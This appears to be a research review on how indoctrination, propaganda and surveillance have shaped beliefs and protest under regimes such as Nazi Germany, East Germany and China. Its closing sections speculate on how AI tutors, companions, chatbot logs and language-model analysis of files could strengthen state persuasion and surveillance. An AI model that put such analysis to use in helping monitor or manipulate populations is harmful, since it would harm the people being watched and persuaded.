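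The new books had more material on the rule of law, "socialist democracy" and the dangers of leaving everything to markets. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. Most of these shifts were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. On the typical question, the new books persuaded about 8 of every 100 students who would not otherwise have held the view the government wanted.

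The new books didn't achieve all of the government's aims. The government also wanted students to identify with a nation of many ethnic groups, but this attitude didn't clearly change. It wanted them to care more about the environment, and they ended up caring slightly less. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in shares or bonds, but were about as politically active as other students.

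Cantoni and colleagues have some evidence that the students' answers were sincere and that they hadn't only learned what to say. More students rated their trust in the police 2 out of 5 than 5 out of 5, which would be unlikely if they were afraid of the authorities. The effect was no different among cautious students, who had the most reason to give safe answers. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general stayed the same, so students weren't giving higher scores to everything. Still, a textbook that teaches how a good citizen talks about officials could change what students say about officials without changing what they believe. A list experiment would have been a better check of sincerity.

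The sample makes it hard to say how large the effect was on other students. Students at China's most selective university had been unusually good at learning their textbooks, but they also have a reputation for liberal views. The study also compares two versions of an official curriculum, so it measures only the effect of switching to the new version. The effect of political education as a whole could be much larger.

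The effect hadn't visibly faded among students who had left school a few years earlier. But it may not be permanent. Two of the same researchers, Chen and Yang, later found that Beijing students became more sceptical of the government once they got used to reading foreign news.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Nazi Germany taught racial ideology throughout the curriculum and also made children join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to race. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects of this indoctrination in surveys from 1996 and 2006, which asked 5,300 Germans seven questions about Jews. They classed respondents as "committed anti-Semites" if they gave very hostile answers to all three questions about Jews' influence, Jews' responsibility for their own persecution, and whether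 Jews exploit their status as victims.

About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, almost three times the share among those born after 1950. After adjusting for education and other differences, the researchers estimated a gap of 5.8 percentage points between the 1930s group and everyone else. The gap in the average score across all seven questions was 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. It fell to 0.2 points when they compared the 1930s group only with other people born before 1950.

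One open conversation with a chatbot about basic income had a similar effect, 0.36 standard deviations, but the researchers measured it immediately afterward. Nazi indoctrination still had an effect more than fifty years after the regime fell, in a country that had since taught the opposite. Some people may have hidden their views from the interviewer, so the real effect could have been larger. Yet about nine in ten people who grew up with this indoctrination were not committed antisemites by the study's definition.

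Comparing birth years can't show that lessons were the cause, because the same children also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger. But the increase was larger in districts where antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912, before the Nazis existed, and war and hunger alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The study's estimates imply an increase of about 4 percentage points in a district where those parties had won no votes, and about 8 where they had won a tenth of the vote.

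The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how antisemitic its young people became. Voigtländer and Voth conclude by elimination that schools and youth organizations probably caused most of the change. Nearly every child went through both, so there is no comparison group of children who avoided them.

Men born in the 1920s don't fit the pattern. They had spent more of their school years under the Nazis than many men born in the 1930s, but were no more likely than other men to be committed antisemites. The researchers suggest that many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. They found that fewer men of this age from places with more antisemitic violence had survived, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

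For conformity to become permanent, indoctrination would have to pass to the next generation, and the study also offers rare evidence on whether it does. In towns with an unusually high share of extremists among people born in the 1930s, people born after 1945 were also more antisemitic, including those born after 1975. Differences in how the towns voted before 1914 did not fully explain this. But across Germany, later generations were much less antisemitic. Families and neighbours seem to have passed on some of what the Nazis taught, but not enough to sustain it at full strength once schools stopped teaching it.

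Ideological schooling also appears to have lasting effects elsewhere in Europe. *Children of the State* uses compulsory schooling reforms in 15 countries and concludes that ideological education increases support for autocratic leadership. It stresses the role of personal contact as well as the content of the ideology.

FEE's *The Long Shadow of Communist Indoctrination* (2025), an article from a free-market advocacy group, describes two other studies, both about careers. In Pirkkala, Finland, 221 ten- and eleven-year-olds studied a Marxist-Leninist curriculum in 1973. As adults they earned about 10% less than a comparison group, apparently because they chose different kinds of work. In Poland, pupils who had one year less of Stalinist schooling because of a 1954 reform were more likely to finish high school and to have jobs decades later. These results are weak evidence about belief, since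 the Polish pupils, for example, may have benefited from spending more time on useful subjects.

### Radio in Germany before and after 1933

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared parts of Germany with better and worse radio reception. Before 1933 the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured it, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, he switched the broadcasts to favour the Nazis, and radio helped them in the campaign for that March's election. Years of news that favoured the democratic government had evidently not made listeners immune to Nazi propaganda.

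Under the dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members. It also led ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities and commit other antisemitic acts. The broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, but had the opposite of their intended effect in places with little such history.

This seems to conflict with Voigtländer and Voth's finding that local radio made no difference, but they measured what people who had been children at the time believed half a century later, while Adena and colleagues measured how people behaved during the period itself. Broadcasts could have encouraged people to denounce their neighbours without changing anyone's lifelong views. People can also denounce a neighbour out of greed or spite.

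Both studies found that propaganda worked best where prejudice already existed. Elsewhere, radio broadcasts had the opposite of their intended effect, while schooling seems to have had a weaker effect but not a reversed one, possibly because adults who disliked a broadcast already had opinions to defend and many six-year-olds did not.

### Radio in Rwanda

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Rwanda's hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses this difference in reception to compare how many people from each village were later prosecuted for taking part. It attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station.

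More of the militia violence came from the station's influence on neighbouring villages than from its direct effect on villages that could receive its broadcasts. People who had heard the broadcasts may have recruited others, or seeing one village join in may have encouraged the next.

Later critics have questioned the study because it recorded where people could receive the station, not who listened. The two may differ a lot in a poor country where many households had no radio. Villages that hills cut off from the signal may also have been harder for militias to reach, although the study tried to adjust for terrain.

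Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* quotes the political scientist Scott Straus, who argues that the broadcasts "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence". The article points out that this could be true even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is correct. A station can add to the killing on average and still have no effect in a country at peace.

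The study also can't show whether RTLM changed anyone's beliefs. Listeners could learn from the broadcasts that the authorities approved of the killing, that nobody would be punished for it, and that refusing might be dangerous. That could be enough to make people take part even if they didn't hate their neighbours. Fear and orders can produce compliance quickly, and the genocide lasted only about a hundred days.

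### Prisoners in China and Korea

The word "brainwashing" entered English in 1950 as a name for what the Chinese Communists were said to do to their opponents. Fear of it grew during the Korean War, when captured American airmen falsely confessed to dropping germ bombs. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed about twenty released prisoners in 1953 and described their captivity in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956).

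The Chinese began by breaking up the prisoners' own organization. They separated officers from their men, removed anyone who emerged as a leader, used informers, and withheld letters from home. They then made prisoners attend long lectures, discuss them in groups, and criticize themselves in public. Those who cooperated could get better food, cigarettes or medicine. Many prisoners made small concessions, such as signing a peace petition. Schein concluded that the programme produced a good deal of collaboration but very few converts.

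Other records of American prisoners support him. Julius Segal, who studied returned soldiers for the US Army, classed about 15% as collaborators and 5% as determined resisters. The other 80% mostly tried to avoid trouble. Of the more than 4,000 Americans who survived the camps, 21 (about one in 200) chose to stay with the Communists. Some had motives other than belief, such as fear of prosecution for informing on fellow prisoners, and most later left China.

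The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied more intense methods in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). In Hong Kong he interviewed 25 Westerners, most of whom had been in Chinese prisons, and 15 Chinese who had gone through thought reform in universities and elsewhere. Interrogators told a typical Western prisoner that he was a spy and demanded a confession. Cellmates hoping to earn their own release shouted at him for hours, and guards might keep him in chains and keep him awake. When he was close to collapse, his captors suddenly treated him more kindly, and he learned that confessing could save him. He then spent months or years in group study, where he had to reinterpret his whole life as a crime against the people.

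Nearly all of these prisoners confessed to something, and some half believed their confessions as they made them. But only a few of the Westerners still defended their captors' views after release. When Lifton contacted many of them again a few years later, most had moved further from those views, though some were still troubled by guilt or confusion.

Lifton's Chinese subjects are weaker evidence that thought reform failed, because they had fled to Hong Kong. Anyone it had fully convinced would probably have stayed in China, where Lifton couldn't interview them. The Westerners are a fairer test, since China expelled most of them whether or not they had changed their minds. But there were only 25 of them, with no comparison group, and they went home to families and countries that rejected what they had been taught.

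Pressure to profess a belief can also teach people to pretend. De Juan, Haaß and Pierskalla argue in *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats* that political training during compulsory military service may have made future officials better at faking loyalty. If so, a regime that relied on their declarations would have promoted people who were good at pretending.

### What the CIA could not do

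American officials feared that their enemies had discovered how to control minds. In 1953 the Central Intelligence Agency began MKUltra, a secret programme that paid for research on drugs, hypnosis, electric shocks and other methods. Its staff gave LSD to people who didn't know they were taking it.

The psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, whom the programme funded in Montreal, tried to erase patients' habits of thought and create new ones. He used drugs to keep patients asleep for days or weeks, gave them intensive electric shocks, and played them recorded messages thousands of times. Some patients lost years of memories. He never showed that he could reliably give them new beliefs.

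The agency's director had most of the files destroyed in 1973, so nobody can assess every experiment. Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, also had the impression that the research wasn't especially careful or well run. MKUltra is also poor evidence about AI because Cameron's recordings couldn't answer a patient's objections or win anyone's trust, which AI does well. But it does suggest that damaging a mind is far easier than giving it a particular belief.

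### Which conditions mattered

Four conditions might explain why some of these methods changed beliefs and others didn't: how old people were, how far they already agreed, whether they could hear other views, and how long the exposure lasted.

| Method | Age | Earlier agreement | Access to other views | Length | Lasting change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi schools and youth groups | Children | Varied by district | Mostly from parents | Up to 12 years | Moderate, after 50 years |
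| New Chinese textbooks | About 15 to 18 | Varied | Some, online and elsewhere | 3 years | Small, after a few years |
| Nazi radio | Mostly adults | Varied by district | Very little after 1933 | Up to 12 years | Not measured |
| Rwandan hate radio | Mostly adults | Unclear | Some | About a year | Not measured |
| Prison camps in Korea | Young adults | Mostly opposed | Almost none | Up to 3 years | Very little |

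Comparing the Korean camps with Nazi schools suggests that a monopoly of information isn't enough to change beliefs lastingly. The prisoners heard almost nothing except their captors' views, and some spent longer in the camps than the youngest German children spent in Nazi schools. Both groups then lived in societies that rejected what they had been taught. More of the children seem to have kept believing it, which suggests that age matters.

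But the children and the prisoners differed in more than age. The children learned from their own teachers, in their own country, and much of what they heard fitted prejudices that people around them already held, while the prisoners learned from an enemy who was starving some of them. So we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from youth and how much from trusting the teacher or already agreeing with what was taught.

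Whether people already agreed with the message mattered in both German studies. In the Chinese study, the new textbooks didn't have a clearly different effect on students whose parents belonged to the Communist Party or who followed foreign media. The books may have avoided resistance by making modest changes to familiar material. If so, an institution can gain more from many small adjustments than from asking people to reverse their beliefs.

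The evidence is weakest on duration. The Polish study compared pupils whose Stalinist schooling differed by a single year, and it measured careers instead of beliefs. No study here compared brief indoctrination with much longer indoctrination of the same kind. Longer exposure plausibly has more effect, but these cases don't show how much each extra year adds.

### What AI would and would not reproduce

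Nobody has followed people through years of persuasion by an AI tutor, companion or assistant, so applying this history to them is inference.

AI tutors would come closest to the methods that worked. They can reach children for years, and a state could make them compulsory and set exams on what they teach. They could also answer each child's doubts individually, which a teacher with forty pupils can't do. But a tutor alone wouldn't reproduce the friends, uniforms and admired adults that made the Hitler Youth attractive. If ideological schooling works partly through personal contact, replacing a convinced teacher with software might weaken its effect. A state would probably influence belief more by adding AI to its schools than by replacing teachers with it.

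Parents can also limit indoctrination. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth, who recalled that children had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition to Nazism. An AI tutor that talked to a child every day could learn what the parents said at home and report it. Parents who knew this might stop voicing their opposition, and the child would then lose the main source of other views.

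AI companions would give people long exposure to a message, perhaps from a source they trust, but would mostly reach those who had chosen to use them. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that systems trained on customers' reactions will tend to tell people what they want to hear and strengthen what they already believe. The German evidence suggests that propaganda works best when it reinforces existing beliefs. Companions may therefore be better at hardening the views of an institution's supporters than at converting its opponents.

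AI assistants could partly recreate a monopoly on information, especially in a country that blocks foreign models. But most of their users would be adults, who already have opinions and mainly ask about other things. Assistants might do more to stop people from forming opposing views on new subjects than to change views they have held for years.

Every listener to Nazi radio heard the same broadcast, including those it repelled. An AI system could avoid this weakness by trying a milder message on people who seemed hostile, or by saying nothing to them. It is uncertain how much this would help, because information about a person has added little to AI's persuasiveness in most trials so far.

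People who hear a message in a broadcast or a classroom know that others have heard it too, and can expect them to act on it. This may be part of how the Rwandan broadcasts spread violence beyond their audience. Someone persuaded in a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't know whether anyone else agrees, so an institution that wanted people to act together would still need meetings, ceremonies or public announcements.

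AI could also do some of what cellmates did in the prisons Lifton studied, such as demanding confessions and pointing out contradictions, at any hour. This would most likely produce many confessions, as it did in the prisons, but being questioned by a machine gives people no more reason to believe what they confess.

The prisoners' quick recovery might be a poor guide to the effects of permanent control, because it happened after they were free. Barnes notes that a persuader doesn't need to change someone permanently if the person keeps coming back before the effect wears off. A regime that never releases its population could keep repeating the message. But the regime would have trouble finding out whether people believed the message, since they would have the same reasons to pretend as Schein's prisoners.

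Researchers could repeat the Chinese textbook study in a country that introduced AI tutors province by province. They could compare pupils who started school a year apart, and survey them again ten years later. The results would be most useful if some pupils had moved abroad by then and could say what they thought without risk.

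## Why dissent survived surveillance and indoctrination in East Germany

For forty years East Germany combined political schooling, a controlled press and one of the densest informer networks ever built, yet it collapsed within months in 1989. This was partly because people had learned to hide what they thought, so neither the rulers nor their opponents knew how little it would take to start mass protests. The regime had also lost the protection of the Soviet army and the closed borders it depended on. Before that, its methods had prevented mass protests for 36 years.

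The Soviet Union set up the East German state in 1949 in the part of Germany it occupied. In June 1953, about 500,000 people joined a revolt that was violently suppressed (Lohmann, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, 1997). According to *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021), the revolt would arguably have ended the regime if the Soviet army hadn't stepped in. Protests were 15 percentage points more likely in places that Western armies had occupied in 1945 before the Soviets took over. About 2.7 million people left the country between 1949 and 1961, when the regime built the Berlin Wall and ordered soldiers to shoot anyone who tried to cross illegally. There were no more mass demonstrations until 1989.

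### What the Stasi knew

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 85,000 staff and 142,000 informers in the 1980s, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). Together they were about one in 75 East Germans. Counts for 1989 are higher, at roughly 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers, or one in 60.

Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. Officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned away volunteers. They rarely forced anyone to inform. Some informers believed in the cause and others wanted help with their careers. The Stasi used what it learned to keep critics out of university, block their promotions and spread damaging rumours about them that contained some truth. It also punished their relatives.

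The Stasi's surviving files would fill 111 kilometres of shelves, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *About the archives*. The archive also holds about 41 million index cards, nearly two million photographs, 22,700 sound recordings, and some 15,500 bags and boxes of paper that Stasi staff tore up or shredded as the regime fell. The Stasi sent East Germany's leaders regular reports on public opinion.

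Surveillance did not warn the regime in time. In January 1989 Erich Honecker, the party leader, said the Wall would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years. The political scientist Daniel Drezner was in East Berlin that autumn and saw no sign that the regime was in trouble. In a passage reprinted in One Free Korea's *Daniel Drezner, on the fall of the Berlin Wall* (2014), he writes that the Stasi counted only a few hundred activists in all of Leipzig, where the mass protests began.

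### Kuran's theory of surprise revolutions

A few months before the Wall fell, Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) explained why revolutions can surprise everyone. His main example was Iran. The CIA judged the shah's position very secure 16 months before he fled, and Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the shah would survive it.

In Kuran's model, people deciding which side to support in public weigh two things. One is how others will reward or punish them, which depends on how many people are on each side. The other is the discomfort of pretending. They ignore the effect of their choice on the outcome, because one person hardly matters. In a simplified version, someone joins the opposition when

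h > c × (1 − S)

where h is the relief of being honest, c is the cost of dissenting alone, and S is the share of people who already dissent openly. If h is 5 and c is 10, the person joins once more than half the population has done so. If better surveillance doubles c to 20, the person waits for three quarters. Persuasion that halves h to 2.5 has exactly the same effect.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Suppose ten people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first protests alone, the second then joins, and each new protester brings in the next until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would remain alone, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to protest.

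The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so an opinion poll would show almost no difference between the two groups. In Granovetter's original version, which is about a riot and groups of 100 people, newspapers would describe one group as a crowd of radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

Monitoring, persuasion and censorship interfere with this chain in different ways.

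| Change to the original ten people | How many protest |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Police jail the person with threshold 4 | 4 |
| Fear of being watched raises everyone's threshold by one | 0 |
| Persuasion makes the person with threshold 9 refuse to join at all | 9 |
| Persuasion makes the person with threshold 1 refuse to join at all | 1 |
| Censors stop the others from learning about the first protester | 1 |

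Persuasion helps the regime most if it works on people who are almost ready to protest, but they are probably the hardest to persuade. Censorship hides how large a protest has grown without making people less willing to join, so it stops working when they can see the crowd for themselves. Monitoring can stop a protest from spreading if the police remove a single person whose participation would lead others to join, but the police have to know who that person is, and fear of them gives people a reason to hide their willingness to protest.

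By the same arithmetic, a small change can set off mass protest in a quiet country. In the group where only one person protests, the second will join only if two others are already protesting. If a stranger joins the first protester, the second person joins too, and then everyone else follows.

### The autumn of 1989

East Germany had several such shocks at once. Hungary opened its border, and East Germans began escaping through it to the West. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, visited East Berlin in October and spoke about the need for change, which encouraged the protesters, according to Buhl (1990). In Leipzig, protests grew out of a weekly prayer vigil and took place on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched, and the security forces held back. More than 300,000 marched on 6 November, and the Wall opened three days later.

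Being held at the same place every Monday probably helped the Leipzig protests. East German media ignored them at first, but anyone in the city could see how many people had come and what had happened to them, and then decide whether to join the following week.

This fits Kuran's theory well. In a second paper, *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that East Europeans had misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of a successful uprising. But a theory of hidden preferences can fit almost any outcome. It can explain a regime's fall by saying that people had been hiding their opposition, or its survival by saying that their thresholds for protesting were too far apart for one person's protest to prompt the next. Evidence from before the event is therefore more useful than explanations made afterwards.

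Between November 1988 and February 1989, a state institute surveyed 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults. Respondents filled in unmarked forms and put them in a sealed urn. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) report the answers in *Opium for the Masses*.

| Statement | Largely or fully agreed | Fully agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I am convinced of the Leninist/Marxist worldview | 64% | 16% |
| I feel closely attached to East Germany | 78% | 23% |
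| Political power is exercised in ways consistent with my views | 65% | 10% |

Much of the support seems to have been sincere but lukewarm. Many respondents may have lied despite the urn, but this seems less likely, because a third were willing to disagree with the first and third statements, so the procedure must have reassured some people. Forty years of political education had apparently produced a good deal of agreement but little commitment, and people who only "largely" agree with how they are governed may not defend the government once it looks weak.

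In Kuran's theory, a chain reaction of protest needs only enough people with low thresholds for joining, ordered so that each person who joins prompts the next. The theory doesn't require everyone to have secretly hated the East German regime, and universal hatred was not the reason it fell.

Lohmann offers a model in which people don't have to hide anything. Ten people would each gain 1 if the regime fell, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Each person who revolts loses some amount between 0 and 1, which only that person knows. If everyone expects the others to stay at home, nobody revolts. But if everyone expects each of the others to join with a probability of about 28%, anyone who would lose less than 0.28 by revolting has reason to join, and the expectation comes true. The regime then has a 57% chance of falling. People's opinions are the same in both cases, and only their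 expectations differ.

Scholars still disagree about why Leipzigers marched. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two co-authors surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Opp concludes that protesters overestimated their influence. Lohmann replies that respondents knew by the time of the survey that the revolt had succeeded, and might have answered very differently if it had failed.

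### What outlived the state

Some preferences people acquired under communism outlasted the regime. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported in 2007 that, after reunification, East Germans were more likely than West Germans to want the state to redistribute income and provide for people. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism longer. The difference was already shrinking, and they calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

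East Germans' support for a generous state long outlasted the regime that encouraged it, but schools and newspapers may not be the reason. East Germans had also lived with secure jobs and cheap housing, and many lost that security after 1990. People can also want a generous state without wanting the Stasi back. The regime had some lasting success in promoting its economic ideals, but that did not preserve its monopoly on power.

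The Stasi gave its district offices unusual freedom in how they worked, so some districts recruited many more informers than others. Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of district borders, which the government had drawn rather haphazardly in 1952. Informers engaged in spying made up 0.38% of a county's population on average, with a range of 0.12% to 1.03%.

The researchers then looked at how people who had lived in these counties in 1989 were doing up to two decades later. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, or about 0.14 percentage points, went with

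- 0.1 standard deviations less trust in strangers,
- €84 less income a month,
- 1.4 percentage points more time spent unemployed.

People from heavily spied-on counties were also less interested in politics, less likely to intend to vote and less likely to start a business. Lower education seems to explain much of the economic effect. The comparison depends on neighbouring counties being otherwise alike. The researchers adjusted for each county's level of participation in the 1953 revolt, its 1933 vote and its industries, but they couldn't rule out every other difference.

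Surveillance's effect on trust matters for the threshold model because people who distrust strangers will want to see a bigger crowd before they join one. Dense surveillance could therefore protect a regime without making anybody loyal, and some of the damage to trust remains after the informers have gone. This distrust may also explain why East Germany stayed quiet for so long when many of its citizens were lukewarm.

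### Western television made people more content

Most East Germans could watch West German television, so the regime never had a monopoly on information. Many scholars assumed this undermined the regime. Kern and Hainmueller tested the idea using the area around Dresden, where distance and hills blocked the signal. In a 1988–89 survey, 64% of young people there never watched Western channels, compared with 2% elsewhere.

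East Germans who could watch Western television supported the regime more. Watching raised agreement with the three statements by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, which the researchers calculate as 11–15%. It also made people more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. Kern and Hainmueller think support rose mainly because East Germans watched for entertainment, which made a dull life easier to bear.

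People's behavior supports the same conclusion. In parts of the Dresden district without Western television, 6 people in 1,000 applied to leave the country each year, about twice the rate in parts that had it. In the town of Weissenberg, residents put up an illegal satellite dish. When the authorities ordered them to take it down, the mayor and local party officials objected that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. In August 1988 the leadership legalized almost all private dishes.

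The survey covered only the young, and television might have had another effect once there were protests to broadcast. Buhl thought Western news had prepared people for change over many years and sped up the revolution once it began. Holger Kern later tested this by comparing areas with and without reception, and concluded that Western television did not help spur the protests, according to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011).

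Personal contact seems to have worked differently from Western television, perhaps because visitors could answer questions about life in the West. After a 1972 agreement made visits easier, districts with fewer travel restrictions received more West German guests. People in those districts protested more in 1989 and cast fewer votes for the communists in the elections that followed.

The Beijing students who got used to foreign news became more critical of their government, but researchers had paid them to read about politics. Without such payment, most East Germans chose entertainment. A government that wants a quiet population may therefore gain more from letting people enjoy AI companions and endless video than from making them listen to lectures.

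### Would it have fallen without Moscow?

Soviet troops had saved the regime in 1953, and several hundred thousand were still stationed in East Germany in 1989. By then Gorbachev's spokesmen were joking about a "Sinatra doctrine", under which Eastern European countries could do things their own way. Few people believed this included East Germany. A writer for openDemocracy recalls thinking that Moscow "would never let go of Germany". The Soviet leadership had other worries, and on the day the Wall opened the Politburo didn't discuss Germany, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

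Soviet restraint may have depended on luck and speed. *Now out of Never* suggests that if events had moved more slowly, hardliners in Moscow might have had time to remove Gorbachev and send in the army. In June 1989, Chinese troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, and China's ruling party is still in power. The open Hungarian border also mattered, because the East German regime had survived for decades partly by stopping people from leaving.

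Money was another weakness for the regime, which also depended on an ally for soldiers. When East Germany ran short of foreign currency, the government of its rival, West Germany, arranged billions of marks in bank credits for it, according to FPRI's *The Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2013).

North Korea shows how long a regime can last without these weaknesses. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. Neighbourhood units report on every household, and the state punishes whole families for one member's offence. The regime has relied on its own army since the last Chinese troops left in 1958. People who escape into China risk being sent back. A 2020 law threatens long sentences for watching South Korean shows, so the rulers evidently don't expect foreign entertainment to keep people content.

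Nobody knows how many North Koreans privately oppose the regime. Refugees can describe life there, but they are the people who wanted to leave. There could be very little hidden dissent, or a great deal that no event has yet turned into open protest, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Any dissent that has survived in private for almost eighty years hasn't helped the people who feel it. North Korea is therefore strong evidence that a regime can last for generations without modern AI, and that hidden opposition doesn't bring one down by itself.

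### What AI could have given the Stasi

The Stasi collected more than it could use. If a metre of shelf holds about 8,000 pages, the surviving files come to nearly 900 million pages. At 300 pages a day, one person would need about 12,000 years to read them. The Stasi's 85,000 staff could in theory have read everything in seven weeks, but no officer could have remembered more than a tiny part of it. Every new question would have taken another seven weeks of reading.

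A language model could process the same text again for each new question. At 500 tokens (words or parts of words) a page and $1 per million tokens, processing the full text once would cost around $450,000, not counting scanning the paper. AI could also have transcribed tapped phone calls and matched names across about 5,700 card indexes. It could have detected that people in different towns were making the same complaint, or that a quiet engineer knew members of three opposition groups.

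This would have made the Stasi much better at finding organizers, but it might not have changed the forecast for Leipzig. The estimate of a few hundred activists may well have been right, and even a perfect list of them would have left out most of the 300,000 people who marched.

To predict the marches, the Stasi would have needed to know how many neighbours had to march before each person would join. Its files recorded what people had said when they thought it was safe, and few would have told an informer their threshold. Many probably didn't know it themselves, since they had never had to decide. Even good estimates might not have been enough, because in the ten-person example an error of one in a single person's threshold could mean predicting one protester instead of ten.

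Records of private chatbot conversations would give a government better information than the Stasi had, at least until people became wary. They might show who was frightened, who was angry and who was waiting for others to act first.

AI surveillance might also damage trust less than informers did. East Germans had reason to suspect their friends, but people who think their phone is listening can leave it in another room and still confide in each other, which would make it easier to organize.

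Better information wouldn't have replaced the Soviet army, closed Hungary's border or paid East Germany's debts. It could have shown Honecker that his support was lukewarm, but he would still have had to believe it and find something to offer people.

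## Does AI surveillance prevent revolt, and does it still need human enforcers?

Facial recognition has made unrest in China somewhat rarer, and earlier digital surveillance helped police there arrest more activists. But these systems didn't prevent mass protests in China in 2022 or in Iran in 2026, and in both countries police or soldiers had to clear the streets. No government seems to have put down an uprising with machines alone, so rulers still depend on people who could refuse orders.

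### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best quantitative evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It uses a database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and matches them with 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police and other security agencies.

Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a subdivision of a province) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that they were a response to it. Security agencies also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

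It is harder to measure whether the AI then reduced unrest, because places with more unrest buy more AI. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police purchases can't change. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help predict whether a place will have unrest too. The researchers checked whether weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect on unrest in places that already had a lot of AI.

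One more standard deviation of AI cut the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter, so a spell of weather that would normally add eight incidents would add six. AI combined with cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that better local government was the real cause.

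The estimate is imprecise, with standard errors that allow anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Only a quarter of the incidents were protests, and police with better technology may also have become better at keeping unrest out of the news. The study compares places within China, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the whole country is angry about the same thing. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

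They did find that repression improved the technology. Within two years of its first security contract from an area with unrest, a company released about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 50%. Many were for commercial customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Arrests instead of benefits

Surveillance may also change how rulers treat people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) theorizes that a ruler who can't tell determined opponents from mildly discontented citizens has to keep the discontented happy, for example with clinics and welfare payments, so that they don't join the opponents. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, it is cheaper for the ruler to arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

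Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different parts of China at different times. He compared changes in counties that had the system with changes over the same years in counties that didn't.

| Stage of the project | Technology | Difference from other counties |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, complete in about 40 prefectures by 2005 | Population databases, ID checks at hotels and stations, internet monitoring | Security spending 4–12% higher, with slower growth in welfare and farm spending |
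| Pilot counties, 2008–2012 | Street cameras | About 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, with slower growth in hospital beds |

The average county had 0.13 political prisoners a year, so Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. Across roughly 660 pilot counties, the increase comes to about 66 extra prisoners a year. That is a small number for a country of China's size, but arresting a few organizers may be enough to stop others from protesting.

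Most of this technology predates modern AI. The places that finished the first phase early may already have cared more about security, although spending had followed similar trends in both groups. The number of arrests also doesn't show whether the police chose the right people, which is the problem behind Anastasopoulos and Lian's calibration dilemma.

By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, which would mean that surveillance had succeeded, or that dissidents had learned to hide, which would mean that it had stopped working. He can't tell from his data which explanation is right.

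According to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that digital surveillance and human informers both deter people from taking part in politics, but that digital surveillance can spread without much resistance because it feels less intrusive. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens follow routine rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying. Hospital staff responded to hand-washing sensors in much the same way.

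### China's protests of 2022

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. In June, when depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, the Covid health codes on their phones turned red. People needed a green code to board a train or enter most buildings, and a red one could mean quarantine. City investigators later said officials had improperly given red codes to 1,317 depositors.

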